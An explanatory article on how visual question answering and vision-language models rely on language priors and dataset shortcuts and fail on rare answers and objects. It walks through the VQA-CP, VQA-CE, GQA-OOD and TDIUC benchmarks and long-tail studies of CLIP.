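# Robustness and language bias in visual question answering models

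## What is visual question answering, and what can go wrong in it?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed a free-form version in which people write any question they like about a picture and the system must produce a short answer. Their intended users included people with impaired sight who want to know what is in front of them.

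A visual question answering (VQA) system that is shown a photograph of an unripe banana and asked "What colour is the banana?" should answer "green". It may instead answer "yellow" because bananas usually are, which Yuan (2021), in *Language bias in Visual Question Answering*, calls a classic example of language bias. It may also fail because its training data contained few questions about bananas with the answer "green". Or it may answer this question correctly but give a different answer to "Which colour does this banana have?", which means the same. These failures have different causes, but more than one can contribute to a single wrong answer.

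### Two generations of systems

From roughly 2015 to 2021 the usual VQA system was an answer classifier, a model that picks its answer from a fixed list learned from one training set. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, write the common design as a chain of four functions:

f(v, q) = c( m( e_v(v), e_q(q) ) )

Here v is the image and q is the question. The encoder e_v turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and e_q does the same for the question. The function m combines the two sets of vectors, and the classifier c gives every answer on the list a score. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model outputs the most probable answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer more probable.

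In the best of the early models by Agrawal and colleagues, an image-recognition network described the whole picture with 4,096 numbers, and a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, described the question. The model converted each description to 1,024 numbers, multiplied the two element by element, and passed the product to a small classifier with 1,000 outputs, one for each of the most frequent answers in the dataset. Those 1,000 covered 82.67% of the answers that people had given. The model could not produce any other answer, even when it was correct. Many later systems used an object detector to propose regions of the image and described each region separately, but those with this kind of classifier could still only choose from a fixed list of answers.

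The image network in such a model was trained beforehand, but nearly everything else was learned from one collection of images, questions and answers. Cadene and colleagues point out that if the words "what", "colour" and "banana" mostly appeared with the answer "yellow", the model could learn to link those words to that answer much more easily than it could learn to find the banana and assess its colour.

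A vision-language model (VLM) feeds image features into a large language model, which then writes the answer. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is a simple case, and it works like this:

1. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, Z.
2. A matrix W maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words: H = W·Z. The results are visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model works with, usually a word or part of one.)
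3. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and writes the answer one token at a time.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens x₁, x₂, …, each of which depends on the image, the question and the part of the answer already written:

P(answer | question, image) = ∏ P(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how much Google's Gemma 3 compresses an image. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens. Each token covers roughly 56 × 56 pixels, so a small object shares its token with whatever surrounds it.

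Alibaba's Qwen models use the same design. In Qwen 2.5 VL, patch vectors enter the language model's context just as token embeddings do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor with the same three parts (encoder, connecting module, language model) that also adds visual features directly to the language model's first three layers. The Qwen team first trained only the connecting module, then the whole system, and included text-only data to preserve the model's language ability.

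This design changes where prior knowledge comes from. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists rich world knowledge among a language model's contributions. A VLM can name a fruit that no VQA dataset contains, and it is not limited to a fixed list of answers. But the text the language model learned from also associates bananas with yellow, and rebalancing a set of questions about photographs is not enough to remove that association.

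Describing a system as a finished language model with vision added later is less accurate for some newer systems. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, image and video tokens. Its visual tokens still enter the same sequence as the words. The makers of the big commercial systems mostly do not disclose their designs.

### When prior knowledge helps and when it harms

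The language prior is the answer that the question, or general knowledge about its subject, makes likely before the image is looked at. In symbols, it comes from P(answer | question), the probability of each answer given the question alone. A question-only model, which receives no image, can estimate nothing more than this. What a VQA system ought to estimate is P(answer | question, image). Bayes' rule connects the two:

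P(answer | question, image) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(image | question, answer)

The last factor measures how well the picture fits each candidate answer. Suppose that 90% of the photographs about which people ask our question show a yellow banana and 10% a green one. A photograph too dark to tell colours apart fits both answers equally well, so the best estimate stays at 90% yellow and it is correct reasoning to answer "yellow". A clear photograph of a green banana might fit "green" a thousand times better. The odds for green then become 1,000 × 10/90, or about 111 to 1, and the prior hardly matters. A system that still answers "yellow" has given the image far too little weight. Rare answers are harder in general because they need stronger evidence from the picture. In this example, the picture must fit "green" nine times better than "yellow" to make the two equally likely.

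Balancing the answers over a whole dataset is not enough to remove the prior, as Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) explain in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. A dataset could contain "yellow" and "green" equally often, but if every banana in it is yellow and every lime is green, a model could still answer from the question alone. Each question needs different answers for different images, so that a model has to use the image to answer correctly. Goyal, Khot and colleagues based their dataset VQA v2 on this idea.

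A prior becomes a shortcut when relying on it improves a model's test score. A shortcut is a regularity in the data that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but was reduced to guessing when the positions changed. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data could not have revealed the problem, because it would contain the same regularity. Researchers therefore use out-of-distribution tests, whose answers are distributed differently from those in the training data.

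Some shortcuts come from the image rather than from language. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss networks that recognise cows by the grass under them. A VQA model that does this uses the wrong part of the image. It lacks visual grounding, which is the dependence of the answer on the part of the image relevant to the question. (Many authors, including the Qwen team, instead use the term for the ability to locate an object in a picture.) A correct answer does not establish grounding, since "yellow" is right for most bananas whether or not the image influenced the answer.

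### Rare answers and reworded questions

The frequent answers in a dataset are its head, and the rare ones are its tail. Whether an answer is rare depends on the question: "blue" is rare for roses but common for violets. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) therefore group questions by type and subject and count the answers within each group. An answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer in its group. For example, if 100 questions about the colour of bananas have 80 answers "yellow", 15 "green" and 5 "brown", the average is 33.3 and the limit is 40, so "green" and "brown" are in the tail.

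A blue rose is a rare combination of a familiar color and a familiar object, but objects themselves can also be rare. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* notes that real-world entities follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few prominent ones appear often and most are rare. A model whose training data included very few pictures of some fruit may be unable to name it, even if the model balances the image and the prior well.

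Consistency means giving the same answer to differently worded questions that mean the same, whether or not the answer is correct. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, argue that it matters in practice because people phrase the same query in many ways, and someone who relies on an assistive device cannot be expected to find the wording that works. Consistency is not enough on its own, since a program that answers "yellow" to every question is perfectly consistent.

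### How tests score an answer

People disagree about pictures, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question and defined

VQA accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave the system's answer. Suppose that six of the ten wrote "green", three "light green" and one "yellow". Then "green" and "light green" both score 1, "yellow" scores 1/3, and "lime green" scores 0, reasonable as it may be. In practice the score is an average over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which keeps it comparable with the scores of humans. That lowers "light green" to 0.9 and "yellow" to 0.3.

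Before comparing answers, the scoring program removes capitals, punctuation and articles and converts numbers to digits. It then accepts only exact matches. Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer measures of word similarity because these tend to group "left" with "right". As a result, "dog" can fail to match "dogs", an example from the survey *Visual question answering* (2025). A VLM that replies "The banana is green" would also score zero, so a tester has to request a short answer or extract one from the reply. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) still uses the formula with the same clean-up rules.

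How often random guessing is right depends on the question format. It gets about half of yes/no questions right if the test accepts one answer to each, and about a quarter of questions with four options. It gets almost no open-ended questions right, because the system has to produce the answer itself.

A system can usually do better than random guessing without the image. If five people answer "yes" and five answer "no", VQA accuracy gives full marks to both answers. "Yes" was also the more common answer in the 2015 dataset, at about 58% of the yes/no questions. For these two reasons, a program that always answers "yes" scores 71% on those questions, which the review *Visual Question Answering* (2016) calls excessively inflated.

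A model can also score above chance on multiple-choice questions by guessing common answers. Agrawal and colleagues offered 18 options per question, so random guessing would score about 5.6%. The options included plausible wrong answers, collected from people who answered without seeing the picture, and always included the ten most popular answers in the dataset. "Yes" was one of these, and choosing it every time scored about 30% over the whole test. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with what the prior alone would achieve on the same questions, which can be far above chance.

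### Telling the failures apart

This example uses three hypothetical models and two photographs. One photograph shows the green banana on a white plate, and the other shows a feijoa, a small green fruit that few photograph collections contain.

| Imaginary model | "What colour is the banana?" | "Which colour does this banana have?" | "What fruit is this?" (feijoa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prior | yellow | yellow | feijoa |
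| Fails on the tail | green | green | lime |
| Changes with the wording | green | white | feijoa |

The model that follows the prior gives the same answer to both wordings. It can name a rare fruit, because "What fruit is this?" has so many possible answers that the model has to use the image, and it correctly answers "green" for a cucumber. The model that fails on the tail does not default to "yellow" for a banana and is also consistent across wordings, but it has seen too few feijoas and names a common fruit that resembles one. The model that changes with the wording can recognise both the fruit and its colour. Its wrong answer is the colour of the plate, so the rewording shifted the answer to another part of the picture rather than towards the usual colour of bananas.

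Real tests seldom separate the causes this clearly. Under Kervadec and colleagues' counting rule, "green" is a tail answer for bananas, so a model that follows the prior also loses points on a test of rare answers, although it has no difficulty recognising green things. To find out which failure caused the error, a tester has to change one thing at a time, by showing the same colour on another object, rewording the question about the same photograph, or asking the same question without a photograph.

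## How was it shown that models answer from the question instead of the image?

The earliest evidence came from Agrawal and colleagues, who released the first VQA dataset in 2015 and compared models trained only on the questions with models that also received the image. Nearly all the models in this section are answer classifiers from before 2021. Vision-language models have since replaced them, but researchers still withhold the image to measure how well a model can answer from the language prior alone.

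### Scores without the image

These are some of the scores on the 2015 dataset, in per cent, for open-ended questions:

| Source of the answer | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer for the question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Question-only model | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Best model with question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
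| People without the image | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

A question type is the first few words of a question, such as "What colour is" or "How many". Using only these words gave 37.54% accuracy. Adding the image raised the question-only model's accuracy by only about 7 points, mostly on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. For some question types, the image didn't help. Accuracy on "How many" questions fell from 43.78% without the image to 40.33% with it.

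The question-only model also did about 10 points better than people who could not see the image. People can draw on common sense, but the model had learned which answers are common in the dataset, and these are not always the ones common sense suggests. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that how often people answered with particular colours, numbers or even "yes" and "no" differed surprisingly depending on whether they could see the image.

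Goyal and colleagues later reported that the answers were unevenly distributed. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" scored 87%. Part of the reason is that people wrote their questions while looking at the picture. People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one, so "yes" was the answer to 98% of the questions starting with "Is there a clock".

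These results show how much a model could gain from the prior, but a model that receives the image might still use the image. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) examined models that do receive it. They often reached their final answer after only half of the question, and they often gave the same answer to a question whatever the image. Models with attention, a mechanism that gives some regions of the image more weight than others, were less likely to repeat an answer across images.

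### Why training finds the shortcut

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that 100 training questions ask for the colour of a banana, that 90 have the answer "yellow" and 10 "green", and that the model chooses from 1,000 answers. A model that knows nothing gives each answer a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.91. It then learns from the words alone to give "yellow" 90% and "green" 10%. The average loss becomes

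0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

The question has removed about 95% of the loss, and even perfect use of the image could only remove the remaining 5%.

The gradient, which determines how much each training step changes the model, shrinks as well. With a softmax, the gradient on the correct answer's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. At the start, its size is almost 1 for each example, or nearly 100 in total. Once the model has learned the prior, it is 0.1 for each yellow banana and 0.9 for each green one, or 18 in total (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9). The 90 small pushes towards "yellow" and the 10 large pushes away from it also cancel exactly in any part of the model that depends only on the question. The remaining gradient can still teach the model to use the image, but only if the model finds a visual feature that separates green bananas from yellow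 ones, and it has only ten green examples to learn from.

*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) likewise explains in general terms that a model can ignore the image without much loss during training if the biases are strong. In the extreme case Cadene and colleagues describe, the model always answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana because the data contain too few bananas of any other colour.

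The prior for bananas is unusually strong. A question such as "What is on the table?" has many plausible answers, so much more of the loss depends on the image. This fits the 2015 results, in which adding the image raised the score by 13 points on "other" questions but only 2 on yes/no questions.

### Pairs of similar images

To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers a question from the first dataset, its answer, and the 24 images that an image-recognition network rated most similar to the question's original image. The workers had to pick an image where the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new image also had to show a woman. Ten other people then answered the question about the new image.

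Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, often because the object was so small that the 24 similar images didn't contain it, or because the question required something rare. One example from Goyal and colleagues is "What color is the banana?" where the answer must not be "yellow", so the balancing could fail where the prior was strongest. In about 9% of cases, the ten people gave the same answer for the new image as for the old one.

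Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced data. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. A question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. Two other models that used the image lost almost 7 points each. Goyal and colleagues took this as confirmation that the models had learned the language priors. However, the drop could have a second cause. The workers chose from images that look alike to a neural network, and these are hard to tell apart even for a model that relies on the image.

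The pairs allow a more direct check. HieCoAtt, a model with attention, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of the pairs and answered both correctly in only 13.5%. After training on balanced data of the same kind, it still gave identical answers in 49.4% of the pairs and answered both correctly in 17.7%. When Goyal and colleagues retrained MCB, its accuracy recovered to 56.08% with a balanced training set of about the original size and to 59.14% with the full set, which is twice as large. About 60% of the total recovery therefore came from having more data.

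VQA v2 weakened the priors but did not remove them. If the answer to ten "How many" questions is always "2", the ten new images must have other answers, say "1" four times, "3" four times and "4" twice. "2" is then correct for ten of the twenty images and is still by far the best guess. Over the whole dataset, the entropy of the answers within a question type (a measure of how evenly they are spread) rose by 56%, but some answers remained much more common than others.

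If every question in VQA v2 had been paired with two images that have different answers, and only one answer counted as correct for each image, a question-only model could not have scored above 50%, because it has to give both images the same answer. It scored 67.01% on the yes/no questions, partly because some questions had no second image and some gave full marks for both "yes" and "no". Across all questions, it scored 44.26%.

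### Different answers in training and test

The training and test parts of VQA v2 also have similar answer frequencies, so whatever prior remains in the training data still helps on the test. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged each of the two VQA datasets so that its training and test parts had different answer frequencies. They called the new versions VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

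They merged the training and validation questions and grouped those with the same question type and answer. "What colour is the dog?" and "What colour is the plate?" belong together if the answer to both is "white", but the dog question goes into another group if its answer is "black". A program then assigned whole groups to training or test. Whenever it placed a group in the test set, it recorded the words in that group's question type and answer, then chose the next training group to cover as many of these words as possible. It stopped adding to the test set once that set held about a third of the data.

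With invented counts for one question type, the result could look like this:

| Answer to "What sport is …?" | Original training | Original validation | VQA-CP training | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0 |
| baseball | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| skiing | 120 | 60 | 180 | 0 |
| surfing | 80 | 40 | 120 | 0 |

In a simplified example, a model that always answers "tennis" to "What sport" questions gets half of them right in the original validation set but none in the VQA-CP test set. In the real VQA-CP v2, "tennis" is the most frequent answer to these questions in training, while "baseball" is the most frequent in the test set. A model can still learn the word "baseball" and what the game looks like from other question types, perhaps "What game are". The 1,000 most frequent training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers, so few correct answers are new to the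 model.

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model once on the original split and once on the new one. These are the scores for the second dataset, in per cent:

| Model | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question-only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
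| The 2015 model with question and image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 73.06 | 34.25 |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

(The first row is not zero on VQA-CP because people disagree, so the usual training answer sometimes earns partial credit.)

The models that use images lost between 23 and 32 points. The 2015 model, which has no attention, lost the most, and its yes/no score on VQA-CP was slightly below the question-only model's. All these models had yes/no scores below chance, at 34% to 41%, so their errors were systematic. In the version made from the first dataset, scores on questions starting "Is there a" fell by about 70%. The usual training answer to these questions was "no", but the test answer was "yes", and the models kept answering "no".

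This is strong evidence that the models carried the training frequencies over to the test, but weaker evidence that they could not have used the image, because the split is very demanding. If every "Is there a" question with the answer "yes" is in the test set, then "no" is almost always right in training, and the training images give the model no reason to answer anything else. It has to transfer what "yes" means from other question types. Agrawal and colleagues considered this fair because a model that can recognise black should be able to say so even if "white" was the usual answer in training.

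VQA-CP became the standard out-of-distribution test for debiasing methods, although some of these turned out to exploit the known reversal of its answer frequencies.

### Shortcuts beyond the question type

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether the rest of the question also gives the answer away. They split each question into a prefix, the question type ("What colour is"), and a postfix, the rest ("the flower"). They then trained six older models on whole questions and tested them on one part, or did the reverse.

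On VQA-CP v2, the model LXMERT scored 40.96% when tested with whole questions, 36.77% with postfixes alone and 21.05% with prefixes alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that postfixes contribute more to the bias than prefixes do, which seems too strong. VQA-CP is designed to make prefixes misleading, which gives postfixes an advantage, and the results on VQA v2 were mixed. LXMERT did slightly better with postfixes (42.23% against 40.24%), but UpDn, a widely used model that weighs the regions proposed by an object detector, did better with prefixes (40.78% against 37.32%). Accuracy with postfixes alone also may not all come from bias, because a model that receives "the flower" and a picture of a red flower could guess that the question is about colour and then use the image properly.

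The question-only model does not have this last problem. When tested on whole questions from VQA v2, it scored 33.33% after training on question prefixes and 35.68% after training on postfixes. So both parts help predict the answer, and a test that changes only the role of the prefix misses some of the language prior.

Peng and colleagues also reversed the word order of the questions, so "what color is the flower" became "flower the is color what". MCAN, another of the six models, still correctly answered 80.4% of the VQA v2 questions it had answered correctly in the normal order. It apparently needed little more than the words themselves, regardless of their order, for most questions.

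Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, had already searched VQA v2 for shortcuts of this kind, including ones that involve the image. They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the picture, and the answer. A program then looked for combinations that occurred in at least about eight examples and turned them into rules. One rule is

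what + sport + (racket in the image) → tennis

which applied to 667 training examples and was right for 98.05% of them. It fails when the picture contains a racket but the question is about a sports field in the background, where people play soccer. The program kept a rule if it was right at least 30% of the time and removed rules that another made redundant.

About 1.12 million rules remained, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects. The rules don't use word order, object positions or relations between objects. Even so, when Dancette and colleagues combined a selection of the rules by voting, the rules scored 42.26% on the validation set, nearly as high as a question-only model (44.12%).

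Dancette and colleagues built VQA-CE (CE stands for counterexamples) from 63,298 examples in the same validation set for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. Unlike VQA-CP, it requires no retraining. UpDn scored 63.52% on the whole validation set and 33.91% on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, scored 67.77% and 39.24%. The question-only model dropped to 11.59% on the counterexamples.

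A low score on VQA-CE does not by itself prove that a model uses these rules, because the selection removes most questions that are easy for any reason and leaves fewer with the answer "yes" or "no", which makes lucky guesses rarer. Stronger evidence is that UpDn and ViLBERT made the same mistakes as some of the rules. One rule predicts "surfing" if the question contains "doing" and the picture shows a man, a surfboard and a hand. It applied to 55 validation examples and was wrong for about seven of them, yet both models gave the rule's answer all 55 times. The question-only model did so for only 23.6%, so the shortcut depended on the picture. However, Dancette and colleagues picked out the rules with the closest agreement, and several others in their list applied to fewer than ten examples. These cases show that the models' answers can follow such rules, but not how often they do.

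A model that reacts to a surfboard in this way does use the image, so withholding the image would not reveal the problem. The model still lacks visual grounding, because its answer does not depend on what the man is doing.

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the kinds of shortcut. Their dataset, VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts"), has one training set with the natural answer frequencies, one ordinary test set and nine out-of-distribution test sets, each meant to break a different link between the input and the answer. The example in the table is a question about the colour of a vase, and the scores are percentages.

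| What is linked to the answer | Example | UpDn | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | "what color" | 32.43 | 36.46 |
| Keyword | "vase" | 45.10 | 51.95 |
| Two keywords | "vase", "flowers" | 56.06 | 64.17 |
| Question type and keyword | "what color", "vase" | 55.29 | 63.22 |
| Object in the image | potted plant | 33.39 | 37.69 |
| Two objects | potted plant, vase | 41.31 | 46.40 |
| Question type and object | "what color", potted plant | 46.45 | 53.54 |
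| Keyword and object | "vase", potted plant | 54.29 | 62.46 |
| Question type, keyword and object | "what color", "vase", potted plant | 56.92 | 67.44 |
| Ordinary test set | | 65.20 | 72.21 |

To find the keyword of a question, Si and colleagues calculated for each word w outside the question type how strongly it is associated with the correct answer a:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / ( f(w) × f(a) / K ) ]

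Here f(w) and f(a) are the numbers of examples that contain the word and the answer, f(w, a) is the number that contain both, and K is the total number of examples. The denominator is the number of examples expected to contain both by chance. If "banana" occurs in 100 of 10,000 examples and "yellow" in 50, they would be expected to occur together 0.5 times by chance. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 80, which indicates a very strong association. The word with the highest value becomes the keyword. Si and colleagues chose objects in a similar way.

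For each shortcut, they then grouped the ordinary test examples, for instance by keyword, and kept only groups in which some answers were much more common than others. The out-of-distribution test set consisted of the rare answers in these groups, which they selected using Kervadec and colleagues' rule of 1.2 times the average.

Both models did worse on all nine sets than on the ordinary test. LXMERT lost between 5 and 36 points, and it scored almost as low on the single-object set as on the question-type set. Si and colleagues infer that the models had learned all nine shortcuts. However, the nine scores are not independent, because 79% of the examples in the question-type set are also in the single-object set. Rare answers may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

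A further experiment by Si and colleagues avoids the second objection because it changes the training data and leaves the test questions alone. They trained UpDn on a fixed number of examples and varied the share that had common rather than rare answers. As the share of common answers increased, accuracy on rare answers fell substantially. Accuracy on common answers rose quickly, then levelled off when examples with those answers made up about 30% of the training data, so the model needed relatively few examples to learn the shortcut.

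## Why do models fail on rare answers and rare objects?

Researchers use "long-tail failure" both for answers that are rare for their question, such as "blue" for the color of a rose, and for objects that are rare in the training data as a whole, such as a night snake. Giving the image more weight may be enough for a model to get the blue rose right, but recognizing the night snake probably requires training on more pictures of night snakes.

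### Rare answers to familiar questions

Kervadec and colleagues built a test called GQA-OOD to measure how much accuracy drops when the correct answer is unusual for its question. They started from GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million questions that a program generated from detailed annotations of photographs. GQA already sorts its questions into groups by type and subject, such as questions about objects on walls. The test works like this:

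1. Keep only the groups with uneven answers. The measure is normalised entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d, where pᵢ is the share of answer i and d is the number of different answers. It equals 1 if all answers are equally common, and a group stays in if its value is below 0.9. A group with 80% "yellow", 15% "green" and 5% "brown" has a value of 0.56, so it stays.
2. Split each group into head and tail by the counting rule from the first section, with a multiplier α that is normally 1.2.
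3. Calculate the gap, (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy. A model that scores 60% on the head and 45% on the tail has a gap of 15/45, or 33%.

Models train on GQA's ordinary training set, so they learn the usual answer frequencies. VQA-CP, in contrast, changes those frequencies artificially. These are some of the 2020 results, in per cent:

| Model | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
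| Most common training answer for the group | 24.1 | 17.8 | 35.4 |
| Question-only model | 34.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 | 14.8 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

The question-only model has by far the largest gap, as expected, since it has only the language prior. All five models that used the image had gaps between 9.9% and 16.6%, so the image helped them a lot on rare answers, but they still did worse on those than on common ones. The gap can mislead on its own. Always giving the most common training answer produces a smaller gap than the question-only model does, but only because its accuracy on common answers is so low.

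An α of 1.2 is also a loose definition of "rare", since it includes answers slightly more common than average. Lowering α leaves only the rarer ones. UpDn's overall accuracy on the validation questions was 60.7%, but its accuracy on the tail was 45.4% at the loosest of three α settings, 33.8% at α = 0.5 and 24.6% at the strictest.

Kervadec and colleagues then trained UpDn on GQA's raw questions, whose answers are more uneven than those in the standard training set. They used a tenth of the raw questions at a time to keep the amount of data similar. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 59.8%, which hid most of the drop in accuracy on the strictest tail, from 24.6% to 18.3%.

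When models got rare answers wrong, they often gave a common answer instead. LXMERT gave a head answer to 25% of the tail questions at α = 1.2 and to 42% at α = 0.3. But this doesn't prove that it ignored the image, because "red" is a reasonable guess for a rose whose color the model can't detect clearly. To separate poor vision from overreliance on the prior, Kervadec and colleagues trained a model that received the objects listed in GQA's annotations instead of the photograph. Its accuracy was nearly the same however rare the answer was.

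This suggests that weak visual evidence causes much of the drop. However, the comparison favors the model with perfect sight, because GQA's questions were generated from the same annotations that the model receives. Those annotations are guaranteed to include what the question asks about, unlike the output of any real vision system.

### Are rare answers too hard, or do models avoid them?

Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, tested this more directly. Their dataset, TDIUC, has about 1.65 million questions of 12 types, including colour, counting and "absurd" questions about things not in the picture. The correct answer to an absurd question is "does not apply". They also made a smaller version, TDIUC-Tail, with only the questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times in the dataset. It has 46,590 training questions and 22,065 test questions.

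They trained the answer classifier MCB once on all of TDIUC and once on TDIUC-Tail alone, then tested both versions on the rare-answer questions. The scores are percentages:

| Question type | Trained on everything | Trained on rare answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6.83 | 84.34 |
| Sport | 71.61 | 93.74 |
| Counting | 4.87 | 29.83 |
| Relative position | 25.16 | 29.59 |
| What an object is for | 16.67 | 17.59 |
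| All questions | 38.55 | 50.11 |

The version trained on far less data did better on every question type. Kafle and Kanan conclude that MCB can learn rare answers but is biased towards common ones because choosing them maximises its overall accuracy.

The colour result is hard to explain without some kind of bias, since the same network went from 7% to 84%, but the experiment also made the task easier. TDIUC has only 16 colour answers, and a model trained on the rare ones never has to consider the others. If the rare colours were just "beige" and "gold", that model would only have to tell beige from gold, while the fully trained model also has to tell beige from white, brown and yellow. A fairer comparison would forbid the fully trained model to give common answers. If it then scored close to 84%, that would mean it had already learned to recognise the rare colours.

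The other rows suggest that bias is only part of the problem. Even without common answers to bias it, MCB got just 30% of the questions about position right and 18% of those about what objects are for. It apparently lacked the ability to answer most of these.

Kafle and Kanan also tested a common question, whether a particular object is present, to which the answer "no" is rare in ordinary datasets. A version of MCB with attention, trained on the 2015 VQA data and another collection, was right on 86.3% of the questions with the answer "yes" and 11.2% of those with the answer "no". After training on TDIUC, where half of these answers are "no", it scored 95.02% and 92.26%, which shows that the network could learn to recognize that an object was missing when its training data was balanced.

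### Giving every answer equal weight

Ordinary accuracy rewards models for avoiding rare answers, so Kafle and Kanan proposed a normalised accuracy. They calculate accuracy separately for each answer within a question type, then average the results. If 90 bananas are yellow and 10 are green, a model that always answers "yellow" has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a normalised accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. The overall score is the average over the 12 question types.

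This changes which models look best:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, a plain network without attention | 81.07 | 31.36 |
| MCB without attention | 79.20 | 39.81 |
| MCB with attention | 81.86 | 42.24 |
| RAU, which works through the question in several passes | 84.26 | 41.04 |

MLP beats MCB without attention by 1.9 points on ordinary accuracy but loses to it by more than 8 points on normalised accuracy. Its lead on ordinary accuracy came from the absurd questions, which make up about 22% of TDIUC and all have the same answer. MLP did 12.5 points better on these, which accounts for roughly 2.8 points of overall accuracy, more than its entire lead. RAU also loses first place to MCB with attention on normalised accuracy, although by a much smaller margin.

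Normalising also shows which question types only seem easy. MCB with attention scored 85.54% on questions about the kind of animal, vehicle or furniture in a picture, but 23.22% after normalisation. The 25 most common answers cover over 80% of these questions. The model's score on sports questions fell much less, from 92.77% to 75.38%. However, the normalised score is noisy. An answer that appears in a handful of test questions counts as much as one that appears in thousands, so a few lucky guesses can move the score.

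### Objects that are rare in the training data

An answer classifier's training data can easily be searched to count how often each answer occurs. Counting is harder for newer systems, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images whose contents nobody has labelled. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated how often a concept appears in such data from the captions alone. For LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs, this meant downloading some 60 gigabytes instead of 10 terabytes.

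Parashar and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for other names of each concept, since a caption may call a tiger "Panthera tigris". A program then found every caption that contained one of the names. Many of these were about something else, such as a tiger shark or Tiger Woods, so the researchers used the language model Llama 2 to check each caption against a definition of the concept. They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions that passed were relevant in a small sample they checked by hand. The method still misses images that show a tiger but don't mention it in the caption.

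They compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP and similar models, which learn to match images with captions. Such a model can name an object by comparing the picture with a sentence for each candidate, such as "a photo of a tiger", and choosing the closest match. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 kinds of object, averages between 60% and 80%, but it is below 10% for more than ten kinds, including the night snake. CLIP doesn't answer questions itself, but VLMs such as LLaVA 1.5 use its image encoder, and the language model can't make up for details the encoder never learned to represent.

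Parashar and colleagues defined the tail as the least frequent 20% of concepts in each of nine datasets. A model trained on LAION-400M averaged 65.7% on the head and 52.5% on the tail. With LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs, the averages rose to 68.6% and 58.4%. More data helped rare concepts more than common ones, but a gap of about 10 points remained.

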